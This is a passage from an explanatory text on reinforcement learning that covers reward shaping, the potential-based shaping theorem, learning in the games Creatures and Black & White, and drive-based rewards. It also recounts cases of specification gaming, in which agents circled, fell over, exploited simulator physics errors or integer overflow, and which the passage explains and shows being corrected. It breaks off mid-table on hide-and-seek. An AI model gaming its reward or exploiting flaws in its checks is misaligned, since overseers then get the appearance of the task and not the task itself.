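With this arrangement the agent cannot change its estimate for one state alone. Suppose the lamp before the food is yellow and flickers, and the agent notices both features equally. Each feature ends up with half of 2.43, or about 1.22. The agent will then value a steady yellow lamp in a room it has never entered at 1.22 on first sight, and a flickering blue one at the same amount. This saves a great deal of trial and error if lamps in other rooms also signal food, but if yellow lamps elsewhere mark a hot stove, the agent will walk towards the stove. The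 same arithmetic produces both results, and no setting of the rule keeps the useful one while removing the harmful one.

The designer can choose which situations count as alike. Sutton (1996) laid several coarse grids over the same space, each slightly offset, and used the cells as features. Two nearby points share most of their cells, so most of what the agent learns about one carries over to the other. This makes sense in an open field, but less so when a thin wall separates the points. In deep reinforcement learning, the network works out its own features during training, so the designer no longer makes this choice directly.

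Without a table, Q-learning also loses its guarantee of converging to the right values, as Watkins had shown in his thesis. The one-step rule for predicting the value of a fixed policy has been proved to converge with some weighted sums of features, but most of its convergence proofs also assume a table.

### The bicycle and the ball

An agent that seldom reaches the reward learns very slowly, because value spreads back from the reward one step at a time. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for progress as well. Researchers call this reward shaping, and a University of Queensland textbook describes it as giving the agent small intermediate "fake" rewards.

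Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a version of Sarsa to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a distant goal. The agent has to keep its balance as it rides, since every turn towards the goal can tip it over. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, quotes their account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, which "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

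Suppose an agent riding a bicycle receives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and no penalty for each step away. In a circle of 20 steps, 10 bring the bicycle closer to the goal, so each lap earns 10. Riding straight earns more per step, 1 against an average of 0.5, but it ends at the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away and reaching it earns another 50, the straight ride earns 150 in total. A circling agent earns the same amount in 15 laps and can then continue to collect reward.

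Discounting limits the total reward from circling but does not remove the incentive to circle. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 52.5. Riding straight to a goal 20 steps away earns bonuses worth about 18, and adding a reward of 40 for arriving would still leave the total slightly below 52.5 after discounting. At this discount factor, riding straight is worth more if the goal is much further away, so the bonus alone may not explain why Randløv and Alstrøm's agent circled. An agent that can barely stay upright may also find a gentle circle much easier than a straight line to a particular place.

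Course slides from Brown University (2024) retell the case differently, describing the extra reward as one for balancing. They suggest that circling could then be the best policy if turning towards the goal is risky. That would also be a trap, but the experimenters described a reward for approaching the goal.

The same slides describe a robot soccer player that is meant to score goals but also earns reward for touching the ball. The rewards for touching it add up until they exceed the reward for scoring. If a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 1, eleven touches earn more than a goal, and touching the ball is much easier. This account is second-hand and is weaker evidence than the bicycle example.

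*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) shows how to avoid the trap in simulated soccer. David Andre and Astro Teller bred a team of eleven programs for the 1998 RoboCup competition, starting from a few simple subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it. Goals were too rare at first to breed from, so they gave partial credit for getting near the ball, for kicking it, and for keeping it in the other half. They capped each kind of credit and scaled it to count for more than all the lesser kinds together. Getting near the ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it at most a hundredth, while a goal was worth at least a whole point, so no amount of kicking could make up for a goal. The team finished in the middle of the rankings and drew with a much stronger side using an offside trap that nobody had programmed.

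Capping works there because evolution uses one score for a whole match. A reinforcement learner receives its reward step by step, and a bonus for each step towards the goal has no natural cap. Such bonuses are still a standard way to explain reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues, for example, introduce it with a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink. Unless the robot loses as much reward for moving the mug away, it could earn a lot by carrying the mug back and forth.

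### A bonus that cannot pay for a loop

The year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then gets a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away, so the rewards around the 20-step circle add up to 10 − 10 = 0.

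The general argument is that the bonuses telescope. Over the first three steps of any route, counting later ones for less, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. As the route gets longer, the exponent in γ³ grows and the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before the bonus is still best after it. Klassen adds that good policies also stay good, because the gap between any two policies stays the same.

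Ng and colleagues also showed that a bonus without this form may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the world. Andre and Teller had such knowledge, since they knew that a match ends and that its credits were capped.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state. In the lamp example, the potentials would be 2.43 for the lamp, 2.7 for the pause and 3 for the food in view. Moving from lamp to pause then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2.7 − 2.43, which is 0. Every other correct step also gives 0, including the meal, where the bonus of −3 cancels the food's reward. But stepping back from the pause to the lamp gives 0.9 × 2.43 − 2.7, or about −0.51. Each mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the agent no longer has to work out which earlier action lost it the meal. Nobody knows the true values in advance, but Ng and colleagues gave ways to approximate them from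 the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals completed. In one of their test worlds, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent with such a bonus makes exactly the same updates as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with estimates higher by the potential. A safe bonus therefore acts as an initial guess that the agent can correct through experience, and it mainly affects where the agent explores.

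### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged, so any flaw in that reward remains. If a racing game already gives more reward for circling than for finishing, the bonus will help the agent learn to circle sooner. The bonus also doesn't fix flaws in the simulated physics.

It also compares policies over their whole future, whereas an agent in training has seen only part of it. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that stands still 50 steps from the goal then earns a bonus of 0.5 on every step. This is harmless in the long run, because standing still for ever and walking to the goal both earn a total bonus of 50 after discounting. Early in training, though, the bonus can encourage the agent to stay put. A potential based on straight-line distance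 will also draw an agent into a dead end that runs towards the goal, and the agent has to learn from experience to leave it.

The designer also has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the last term of the sum remains, and a bicycle that fell over close to the goal would keep its bonus for getting close.

The theorem also does not determine which features the agent learns to value. The best policy in the training world may fit several of them equally well, as it did for the yellow gem and the red line, and this ambiguity remains if a bonus leaves that policy unchanged.

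*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 test on a simulated humanoid robot, found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly. But the size of the bonus mattered much less than with ordinary bonuses, which saves the designer a lot of tuning.

Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a hungry animal has almost the same form. The animal is rewarded for reducing a drive, so the negative of the drive acts as a potential and the rewards telescope. A simulated animal with this reward therefore cannot gain by starving itself before a meal. If its designer adds a separate reward for sweetness, however, the animal can again collect reward in a loop, tasting saccharin all day without reducing its hunger.

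## Simulated creatures with drives, from 1996

The computer game Creatures went on sale late in 1996. The player hatches small furry animals called norns and raises them until they can look after themselves. Norns learn roughly as Hull had said real animals do, by finding out what relieves their drives. Zucconi (2020), in *The AI of Creatures*, compares the game to an elaborate Tamagotchi, the pocket-sized virtual pet, except that norns can learn from experience, from each other and from the player. The player teaches a norn by stroking it as a reward or slapping it as a punishment.

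Grand, Cliff and Malhotra described the design in *Creatures* (1996), shortly before the launch. They called the project engineering rather than science and wrote that the sales figures would be their results. Their paper is therefore good evidence of how a norn learned, but much weaker evidence of what norns went on to do.

### How a norn chose what to do

A norn's brain had about 1,000 simulated neurons in nine groups, or lobes, with some 5,000 connections between them. It had to be small because a home computer of the time might need to run ten norns at once.

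Two of the lobes directed the norn's attention to one object at a time, selected by how strongly and how often each object stimulated the norn. The norn's next action applied to that object, so it never had to work out which of several objects to act on.

Most of the other neurons belonged to three lobes that worked in sequence. The perception lobe collected about 128 inputs, including the norn's drives. The concept lobe had 640 cells, each of which took one to four of those inputs and fired only when all of them were active. One cell might fire whenever the norn was hungry, and another only when it was hungry and looking at a carrot. The decision lobe had 16 cells, one for each possible action, such as walking west or activating the object in view. Each added the signals for its action and subtracted those against it, and the norn took the action with the highest total. The weights of the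 connections between concepts and actions stored what the norn had learned.

There are about 11 million ways to choose up to four inputs from 128, so 640 cells could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Each cell began with a random combination of inputs. It kept that combination as long as the combination continued to be involved in reward and punishment. Otherwise, the cell eventually disconnected and tried another. A norn could learn only about combinations that one of its cells had found. Grand and colleagues admit that this caused a number of problems, "but on the whole it works".

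### How drives became reward and punishment

Each of a norn's drives, such as hunger or pain, was the concentration of an imaginary chemical in its body. Events in the game released other chemicals that raised or lowered the drives, through two reactions:

DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

In the first reaction, whatever raises a drive also produces Punishment, which strengthens the connections against what the norn has just been doing. In the second, whatever lowers a drive also produces Reward, which strengthens the connections in favour of that behaviour. One event can produce both Reward and Punishment, as when a shower lowers hotness, coldness and tiredness but raises sleepiness. The shower can therefore be a net reward for a hot, tired norn and a net punishment for a comfortable one.

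The second reaction needs both of its ingredients, so when a norn is not hungry, the food has no hunger chemical to react with and eating produces no Reward. Suppose a berry can remove 3 units of hunger, and eating it also raises tiredness by 1.

| Hunger before the berry | Reward | Punishment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To learn to eat when hungry and stop when full, the norn must also tell the two conditions apart. If its only relevant cell fired for "berry", the weight from that cell to eating would settle at some average of good and bad meals, and the norn would eat or refuse berries regardless of its hunger. Because the drives are among the brain's inputs, another cell can fire for "hungry and berry". That cell's connection to eating strengthens each time the norn eats a berry while hungry, and the cell doesn't fire at other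 meals. When the norn is full, only the "berry" cell fires, and meals eaten when full have weakened that cell's connection to eating.

A norn often has to take several actions to get food. So that the earlier actions are reinforced too, each connection has a sensitivity to reward and punishment, which rises when the connection carries a signal to the action the norn is taking and then fades. Suppose a norn walks west, presses a lift button and eats, and the sensitivity halves with each further action. The connection that led to eating gets the full effect of the Reward, the one that led to pressing the button gets half, and the one that led to walking west gets a quarter. Sutton's method spreads its corrections in the same proportions when λ is 0.5.

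Sutton's rule spreads the difference between what was predicted and what happened. Grand and colleagues describe no such comparison, so a meal that a norn has eaten a hundred times in the same place still strengthens every connection that was recently active. Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a light that added no information, but a norn would presumably keep learning about it. The norn's rule also strengthens actions that merely coincide with a reward. If the player strokes a norn for eating a carrot just as it turns and walks west, it becomes more likely to walk west.

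### Two speeds of learning

Every connection in a norn's brain had a short-term weight, which affected the norn's behaviour, and a long-term weight, which changed more slowly. Reward and punishment changed the short-term weight, and the two weights then drifted towards each other. For example, suppose an injury adds 1 to the short-term weight against an action. At each later step, the short-term weight closes half the gap between them, and the long-term weight closes a tenth.

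| Time | Short-term weight | Long-term weight |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the injury | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 step later | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 steps later | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 steps later | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Many steps later | 0.17 | 0.17 |

At first the norn strongly avoids the action, but later it keeps only about a sixth of that reluctance. Six such injuries, spaced well apart, would bring the long-term weight to 1. Grand and colleagues sensibly reason that the norn needs strong reluctance just after a bad result, because whatever tempted it is usually still in front of it. They add that the lasting lesson should be milder, because the first experience of a situation may be worse than most.

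### A big green thing with staring eyes

Concept cells respond to parts of a situation as well as the whole, so a norn can apply what it has learned to an object it has never encountered. A new situation with features A, B, C and D can activate cells that learned about D alone or about A, B and D together, but not a cell for B, C, D and E, because E is missing.

Grand and colleagues illustrate this with a norn that meets a big green thing with staring eyes for the first time. It has learned that it goes badly to kiss things with staring eyes or to hit big things, especially big green ones. Both lessons apply, so kissing and hitting score low and the norn takes some other action. If the object turns out to be an exception, the experience changes the cells for the full combination of features as well as the cells for its parts. As long as the fuller combinations fire more strongly, the norn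 can gradually learn the exception without losing the rule.

With a norn's brain, the berry creature would treat its first stone in much the same way. Suppose it has eaten many berries, so that "red", "round" and "red and round" each have a settled weight of 1 in favour of eating. A stone is red and square, so it starts with a score of 1 from "red", and the creature bites it. The pain takes 3 off the short-term weight of each active cell: "red", "square" and "red and square". As before, a sixth of the effect lasts.

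| Object | Score for eating, before the stone | Just after | Once the shock has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry (red, round) | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Stone (red, square) | 1 | −8 | −0.5 |
| Leaf (green, round) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red flower | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |

For a while the creature is not inclined to eat berries, although berries have never hurt it. A learner whose aversions did not fade would stop eating berries and never find out that they were still good, which could be dangerous. This creature's score for berries recovers to 2.5 without any new experience, while its score for stones stays below zero. One bite is enough for it to learn the difference because it has a cell for "red and square". Without that cell or one for "square", the stone's final score would be 0.5, and the creature would probably bite it again.

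The example with the staring eyes may overstate how well the real norns could generalise. Grand and colleagues describe a visual system with one neuron for the presence of each kind of object, and they mention none for size, colour or eyes. A norn could still apply what it learned in one bodily state or combination of events to another, but it is not clear how it would see that an unfamiliar object was green. The designers also built another mechanism for generalisation, in which cells competed to represent a pattern, but it caused trouble and they left it disconnected.

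### Friends, chases and honey

The designers saw norns apparently cooperating to play with a ball, and chases that seemed to come from "unrequited love". They cautioned that it was very hard to tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from the human habit of seeing human motives in animals.

The caution is justified because the norns' design allows a simpler explanation. If playing with a ball lowers one of a norn's drives, a norn that has learned this will go to the ball and push it whenever that drive is high. Two such norns beside one ball will appear to be playing together, even if neither has learned anything about the other. Testing this would mean checking whether a norn plays differently when the second norn is absent, or when something else keeps returning the ball. Grand and colleagues report no such comparison.

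Eating is a clearer case of how learning can go wrong. A norn's metabolism turns starch into glucose and energy, but the norn gets Reward when its hunger drive falls, even if the food gave it little nourishment. According to the Creatures Wiki, which players of the series maintain, foods such as honey lower hunger far more than they nourish. A norn near honey should therefore learn to eat it and may ignore more nourishing food, much as rats work for saccharin. The designers wanted norns to keep themselves fed, but the hunger drive measured this only approximately. Norns in later games had three kinds of hunger, according to the wiki, including one for protein and one for starch, and each led them to different kinds of food.

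### The creature in Black & White

In Black & White, which Lionhead Studios released in 2001, the player is a god who needs the worship of villagers and raises a single creature. The creature helps or hinders the player depending on its upbringing. Wexler's student paper *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2002) explains the creature's mind, drawing on an account by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer.

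The creature had a set of desires, such as hunger and anger. Perceptrons, simple neural networks that add up weighted inputs, represented how strong each desire was. A perceptron for hunger might give one weight to low energy and another to the sight of food. A fixed table then matched the desire to a type of action, so a hungry creature looked for something to eat. The designers supplied that link in advance, but the creature had to learn which things were worth eating. It might begin by biting a fence, find that it tasted horrible and did little for its hunger, then change its beliefs about food and leave fences alone.

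It also learned from the player, in more ways than a norn could. Besides learning from strokes and slaps, it treated an order as evidence that the task was a good one, and it imitated villagers, other creatures and the player. If a player repeatedly ordered it to attack one type of villager, it might later attack them without an order.

The creature stored its beliefs about types of object in decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, each about one attribute, that ends in an answer. Wexler reproduces an example from Evans in which a creature has attacked nine towns and the player has responded to each attack with a number between −1 and 1.

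| Tribe | Side | Defence | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celtic | friendly | weak | −1.0 |
| Celtic | enemy | weak | +0.4 |
| Norse | friendly | strong | −1.0 |
| Norse | enemy | strong | −0.2 |
| Greek | friendly | medium | −1.0 |
| Greek | enemy | medium | +0.2 |
| Greek | enemy | strong | −0.4 |
| Aztec | enemy | medium | 0.0 |
| Aztec | friendly | weak | −1.0 |

The creature builds a decision tree from these that first checks whose side the town is on. It leaves friendly towns alone. It attacks enemy towns with weak defences and avoids those with strong ones. If an enemy town has medium defences, the creature attacks it if the tribe is Greek and spares it if the tribe is Aztec.

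To build the tree, the program finds the attribute that best sorts the episodes into groups with similar feedback, then does the same within each group. Evans based the method on ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan that measures the disorder within the groups as entropy. A simpler measure of disorder is the sum of the squared distances between each episode's feedback and its group's average. For all nine episodes together, this sum is 2.62. Grouping by defence reduces it only to 2.48 and grouping by tribe to 2.52, but grouping by side reduces it to 0.40, so the program splits the episodes by side first.

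The method learns fast because a single stroke or slap can add a branch, but it can also learn too much from one episode. The creature treats Greeks and Aztecs differently because of one attack on each, which received feedback of 0.2 and 0 respectively. The player may have disliked the Greeks, or may just have been in a better mood when the creature attacked them.

Other trees fit the nine episodes equally well. If the program counted only whether the feedback was positive, sorting the episodes by tribe would leave slightly less disorder than sorting them by side, with an average entropy of 0.53 against 0.54. The tree would then check the tribe first, and the creature would learn never to attack the Norse. None of the nine episodes involved a weakly defended enemy Norse town. A creature with Evans's tree would attack such a town, but a creature with the other tree would not. The player's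 nine responses do not favour either choice, so the decision depends on how the program measures disorder.

A tree also needs contrasting episodes. A player's guide, *Black&White creature training*, warns against punishing the creature for defecating in the wrong place without ever praising it for using the right one. The creature then concludes that defecating is always bad and becomes a "self-constipating creature". The tree-building method would explain this. If all the feedback is bad, the episodes already form a perfectly orderly group, so the tree ends with "no" before the program has separated them by place. If the creature is also praised for using the right place, the feedback varies, and the program can use place to separate the good episodes from the bad.

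PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world* describes patting the creature when it ate a pig and slapping it when it ate a villager. To the player, this felt convincingly like a conversation about ethics, and the creature could later be trusted to tend crops and put out fires alone. But a pig and a villager differ in many ways, including the number of legs, and two meals could not show the creature which difference mattered. The trade publication Game Developer describes the creature's decision trees as learning to predict the player's reaction. That is a fair description, because the creature had no access to the player's reasons apart from those reactions.

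One well-known mishap came from an incomplete rule, not from learning. In a story Eurogamer published in 2026, a creature told to eat the nearest nutritious thing reached for its own leg. The leg was nutritious and nothing was nearer, so the creature was following its rule correctly, but nobody had thought to exclude its own body. A player could try to train the creature out of the habit by slapping it, but the proper fix is to change the rule.

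### Drives as a distance

In Creatures each drive had its own reactions, and the designers had to decide separately how much each one mattered. Keramati and Gutkin put all the drives into one formula. They treat the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity it regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and they define drive as the distance from that point to the set point:

drive = (gap₁ⁿ + gap₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

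Each gap is the difference between a quantity and its set level, ignoring the sign. If n and m are both 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The reward is still the fall in drive. Keramati and Gutkin choose n greater than m and m greater than 1 because the formula then reproduces four facts about animals: a bigger meal is more rewarding, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, a further loss is more punishing to a hungrier animal, and an unrelated need makes food less rewarding.

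The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and a berry lowers hunger from 3 to 0. If the animal is not thirsty, its drive falls from 9 to 0, giving a reward of 9. If its thirst is 4, its drive falls from √(81 + 256), or about 18.4, to 16, giving a reward of only 2.4. Thirst accounts for most of the drive in the second case, so removing the hunger reduces it only slightly. An animal with this reward will tend to deal with its most urgent need first, without a separate rule for setting priorities.

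### What a cycle of hunger pays

If a designer rewards a creature for eating but doesn't punish it for getting hungry, the creature can gain reward repeatedly by letting its hunger rise and then eating. For example, if only reductions in hunger count, a creature whose hunger goes from 2 to 5 and back to 2 gains 3 each time it repeats the cycle. If increases count equally, it loses 3 on the way up and gains 3 on the way down, for a total of 0 without discounting.

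Leaving out the punishment does more damage with the curved drives that Keramati and Gutkin prefer. The table includes one such drive, equal to the square of the hunger.

| Hunger | Reductions only, straight drive | Reductions only, squared drive | Increases punished equally, either drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 2 | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 7, 10, 7 | 3 | 51 | 0 |

With a linear drive and hunger that rises at a fixed rate, eating can only undo the hunger that has built up, so the creature cannot increase its total reward unless it makes itself hungrier, for example by running about for no reason. With a squared drive, it can get more reward just by staying hungry. Meals of the same size bring more than five times as much reward when its hunger stays between 7 and 10 as when it stays between 0 and 3, so the reward favours a life near starvation.

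The norns had some protection, since whatever raised a drive by the first reaction also produced Punishment. But the proportions in each reaction were genetic, and norns' genes could mutate when they bred. A norn that inherited a first reaction producing less Punishment could get more Reward than Punishment by raising a drive and then relieving it. Grand and colleagues describe no such norn, but the two reactions would allow one.

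Discounting makes the full version stricter. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The creature cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by making the sum in the second bracket smaller, which means getting close to the set point soon and staying there. This is the step-by-step version of Keramati and Gutkin's proof that collecting reward and keeping the body stable are the same task. The example of the animal that starved before eating showed that the proof fails without discounting.

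The formula also shows why this reward must differ slightly from the safe bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell. A bonus of exactly their form would be the old drive minus γ times the new one. Its total would be D₀ whatever the creature did, as long as the creature stayed alive and its drives stayed within limits. That is ideal for a bonus added to another reward, but a creature with no other reward would have no reason to eat.

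### Acting before the need arises

An agent with this reward can learn to prevent a disturbance. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

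The simulated agents could start warming up at the cue or do nothing, and the ethanol arrived an hour later either way. Warming up in advance kept their temperature closer to the set level, so the agents were punished less and gradually learned to do it. When the cue appeared without ethanol, the same response pushed their temperature away from the set level.

Here the reward measured the right quantity, and the agents had learned the best response to a world in which the cue predicted ethanol. When the cue stopped predicting ethanol, the agents could find this out only by overheating. The animals' response had weakened after four days of the cue without ethanol.

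Another error can come from misjudging how much a meal will reduce a drive. A body absorbs food slowly, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and texture to estimate the effect in advance. If a food tastes more nourishing than it is, the animal gets a reward for a reduction in drive that never comes. They use this to explain overeating of very palatable food, and the same explanation would apply to norns eating honey.

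### A body with two appetites

Deep reinforcement learning made it possible to give such drives to an agent that also has to learn to walk. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints. It lived in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, and its body contained a red and a blue nutrient, each with a target level of 0. The animal died if either level went above 1 or below −1.

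In the standard version of its metabolism, both nutrients fell slowly all the time, and each ball raised the nutrient of its own colour by 0.1. At the rates the researchers chose, an animal that ate nothing would die after about five and a half minutes of simulated time. An animal needed about 90 balls of each colour to keep both nutrients level for a full 50-minute episode, but it could also die by eating too much.

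The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for leaning over and for effort, which the researchers added to make training easier. Eating a red ball therefore earns 9 for an animal whose red nutrient is at −0.5, and 1 for an animal at −0.1. At −0.05 it earns nothing, because the ball takes the animal as far above the set point as it had been below. At 0 the reward is −1. A full norn got no Reward for eating, whereas this animal is punished, even if eating has no other drawback.

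Squaring the distance also keeps the two appetites separate, so the value of a red ball depends only on the red nutrient, however badly the animal needs blue. In the version Keramati and Gutkin recommend, an urgent need for blue would reduce the value of a red ball.

Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether such agents behave like real animals over long periods when their needs conflict. Biologists study this by giving an animal only one food, with the wrong balance of two nutrients, so it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units each of a red nutrient and a blue one, but its only food has twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three compromises.

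| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | gets as near to the ideal point as the food allows |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | eats as much too much red as too little blue |
| No interaction | 20 | 10 | gets enough blue and ignores the excess of red |

The researchers produced all three patterns by changing the metabolism while keeping the reward the same. The standard body produced the first pattern. For the second, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other, unit for unit, so the animal was in balance when the surplus equaled the shortage. For the third, the body instantly discarded any extra red, and red never left its set level. They trained the animals first, then fixed their policies and tested them on the unbalanced diets. In further simulations, giving the two needs different weights also changed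 the long-term diet in a controllable way.

The third animal eats twice the ideal amount of red food because it needs the blue in it, and its body discards the red. An observer who saw only this animal might mistakenly conclude that it craved red food. The same reward produced a moderate eater in one body and an apparent glutton in another, so to predict what an agent with several drives will do, a designer has to know how its body works as well as what its reward measures.

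The berry creature has to find out which features of an object make it food, but the simulated animal in this test did not. It had separate distance sensors for red and blue food, and each colour always supplied its own nutrient. It still had to learn how to walk, when to eat and which colour it needed.

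## Strategies that exploit the simulated world, 1994 to 2020

Yoshida and colleagues changed what their animals ate by changing how the animals' bodies worked. The world outside the body affects behavior just as much, and it often contains flaws that its designers notice only after an agent starts to exploit them.

### Creatures that won by falling over

In 1994 Karl Sims presented simulated creatures whose bodies and brains evolved together. Each was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that turned the joints. To breed creatures that could travel over land, Sims scored each by its average speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and stiff and to fall over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

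Falling works because a tall body starts with energy it didn't have to produce. When a 10-metre pole tips over, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Any mutation that makes the body taller therefore helps immediately, while legs are useless until several parts work together. A real tower would fall the same way, so the simulated physics was not at fault. Sims corrected the starting position by letting each body settle under gravity before scoring began.

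Sims took the same precaution in a contest where two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to get control of it. The score depended mainly on their final distances from the cube:

score = 1 + (opponent's distance − own distance) / (sum of both distances)

A creature that finished 1 metre away, with its opponent 3 metres away, scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. The easiest way to get close would have been to fall onto the cube. To prevent this, Sims let the bodies settle and made each creature start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. The creatures then evolved better tactics, such as pushing the opponent away or covering the cube. The most successful batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

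Correcting the scoring rule once is not always enough. Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah then scored them instead by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the next creatures were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. They scored almost ten times as much as before without jumping.

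### PolyWorld's free meals

A population can exploit its world even when nobody is scoring it. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world of organisms that could see, move, eat, fight and mate. Each had a neural network whose connections changed during its life. Every action used energy, and dead organisms became food. At first, the program helped each population by breeding from organisms that ate, mated and moved well. Once a population could sustain itself, only survival and reproduction counted.

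Several simulations produced what Yaeger calls "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. They were most common in early versions, where newborns arrived with energy that their parents had not given up. Suppose a newborn has 50 units of energy, and its parents use 20 units to mate, kill it and eat it. The parents gain 30 units if the simulation creates the newborn's energy at birth, but lose 20 if they have to supply it themselves.

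When Yaeger made parents supply their offspring's energy, cannibal colonies became occasional and appeared near the corners of the simulated world. He tested the apparent explanation, free food, by removing the food that dead organisms left behind. Similar colonies still appeared, and their main advantage turned out to be that a mate was always nearby. Few accounts of this kind include such a test.

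Other populations survived without exploiting an error because the world was easy. In one world whose edges wrapped around, the organisms ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Other populations ran around the border, where they found mates and the remains of earlier runners. Neither strategy needed sight, though Yaeger had built PolyWorld on the assumption that it would be useful. Organisms that sought out food and circled it, or followed one another, appeared only in the latest simulation.

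### Errors in simulated physics

A computer simulates motion in small time steps. Sims's first swimming simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring is the simplest example of how this can happen. Its energy should stay constant, but at each step Euler's method multiplies it by

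1 + (ωΔt)²

Here Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 1 per cent in energy over 100 steps. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times its starting value in the same number of steps, so rapid movement creates energy from nothing.

Cheney and colleagues' soft robots exploited the length of the simulator's time steps. To save computing time, the simulator used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. At 1 metre per second, a cell falls 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 centimetre in a step ten times as long, so the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift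 quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, which the aircraft caught with a hook. It had to stop the aircraft without putting too much force on it or its pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by producing a force too large for the computer to store. If the largest number a program can store is 65,535, for example, it may record 65,536 as 0. In this way, the simulator sometimes recorded no force in a landing that would have wrecked a real aircraft.

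### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The most fully documented case comes from deep reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, in a space with randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents could move, grab an object in front of them, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

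Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody received any reward. On each later step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. The agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

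Because one team's gain was the other's loss, each successful strategy gave the opponents a new problem to solve. The agents went through six stages.

| Stage | Total games played | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | about 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | about 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
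| 4 | about 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
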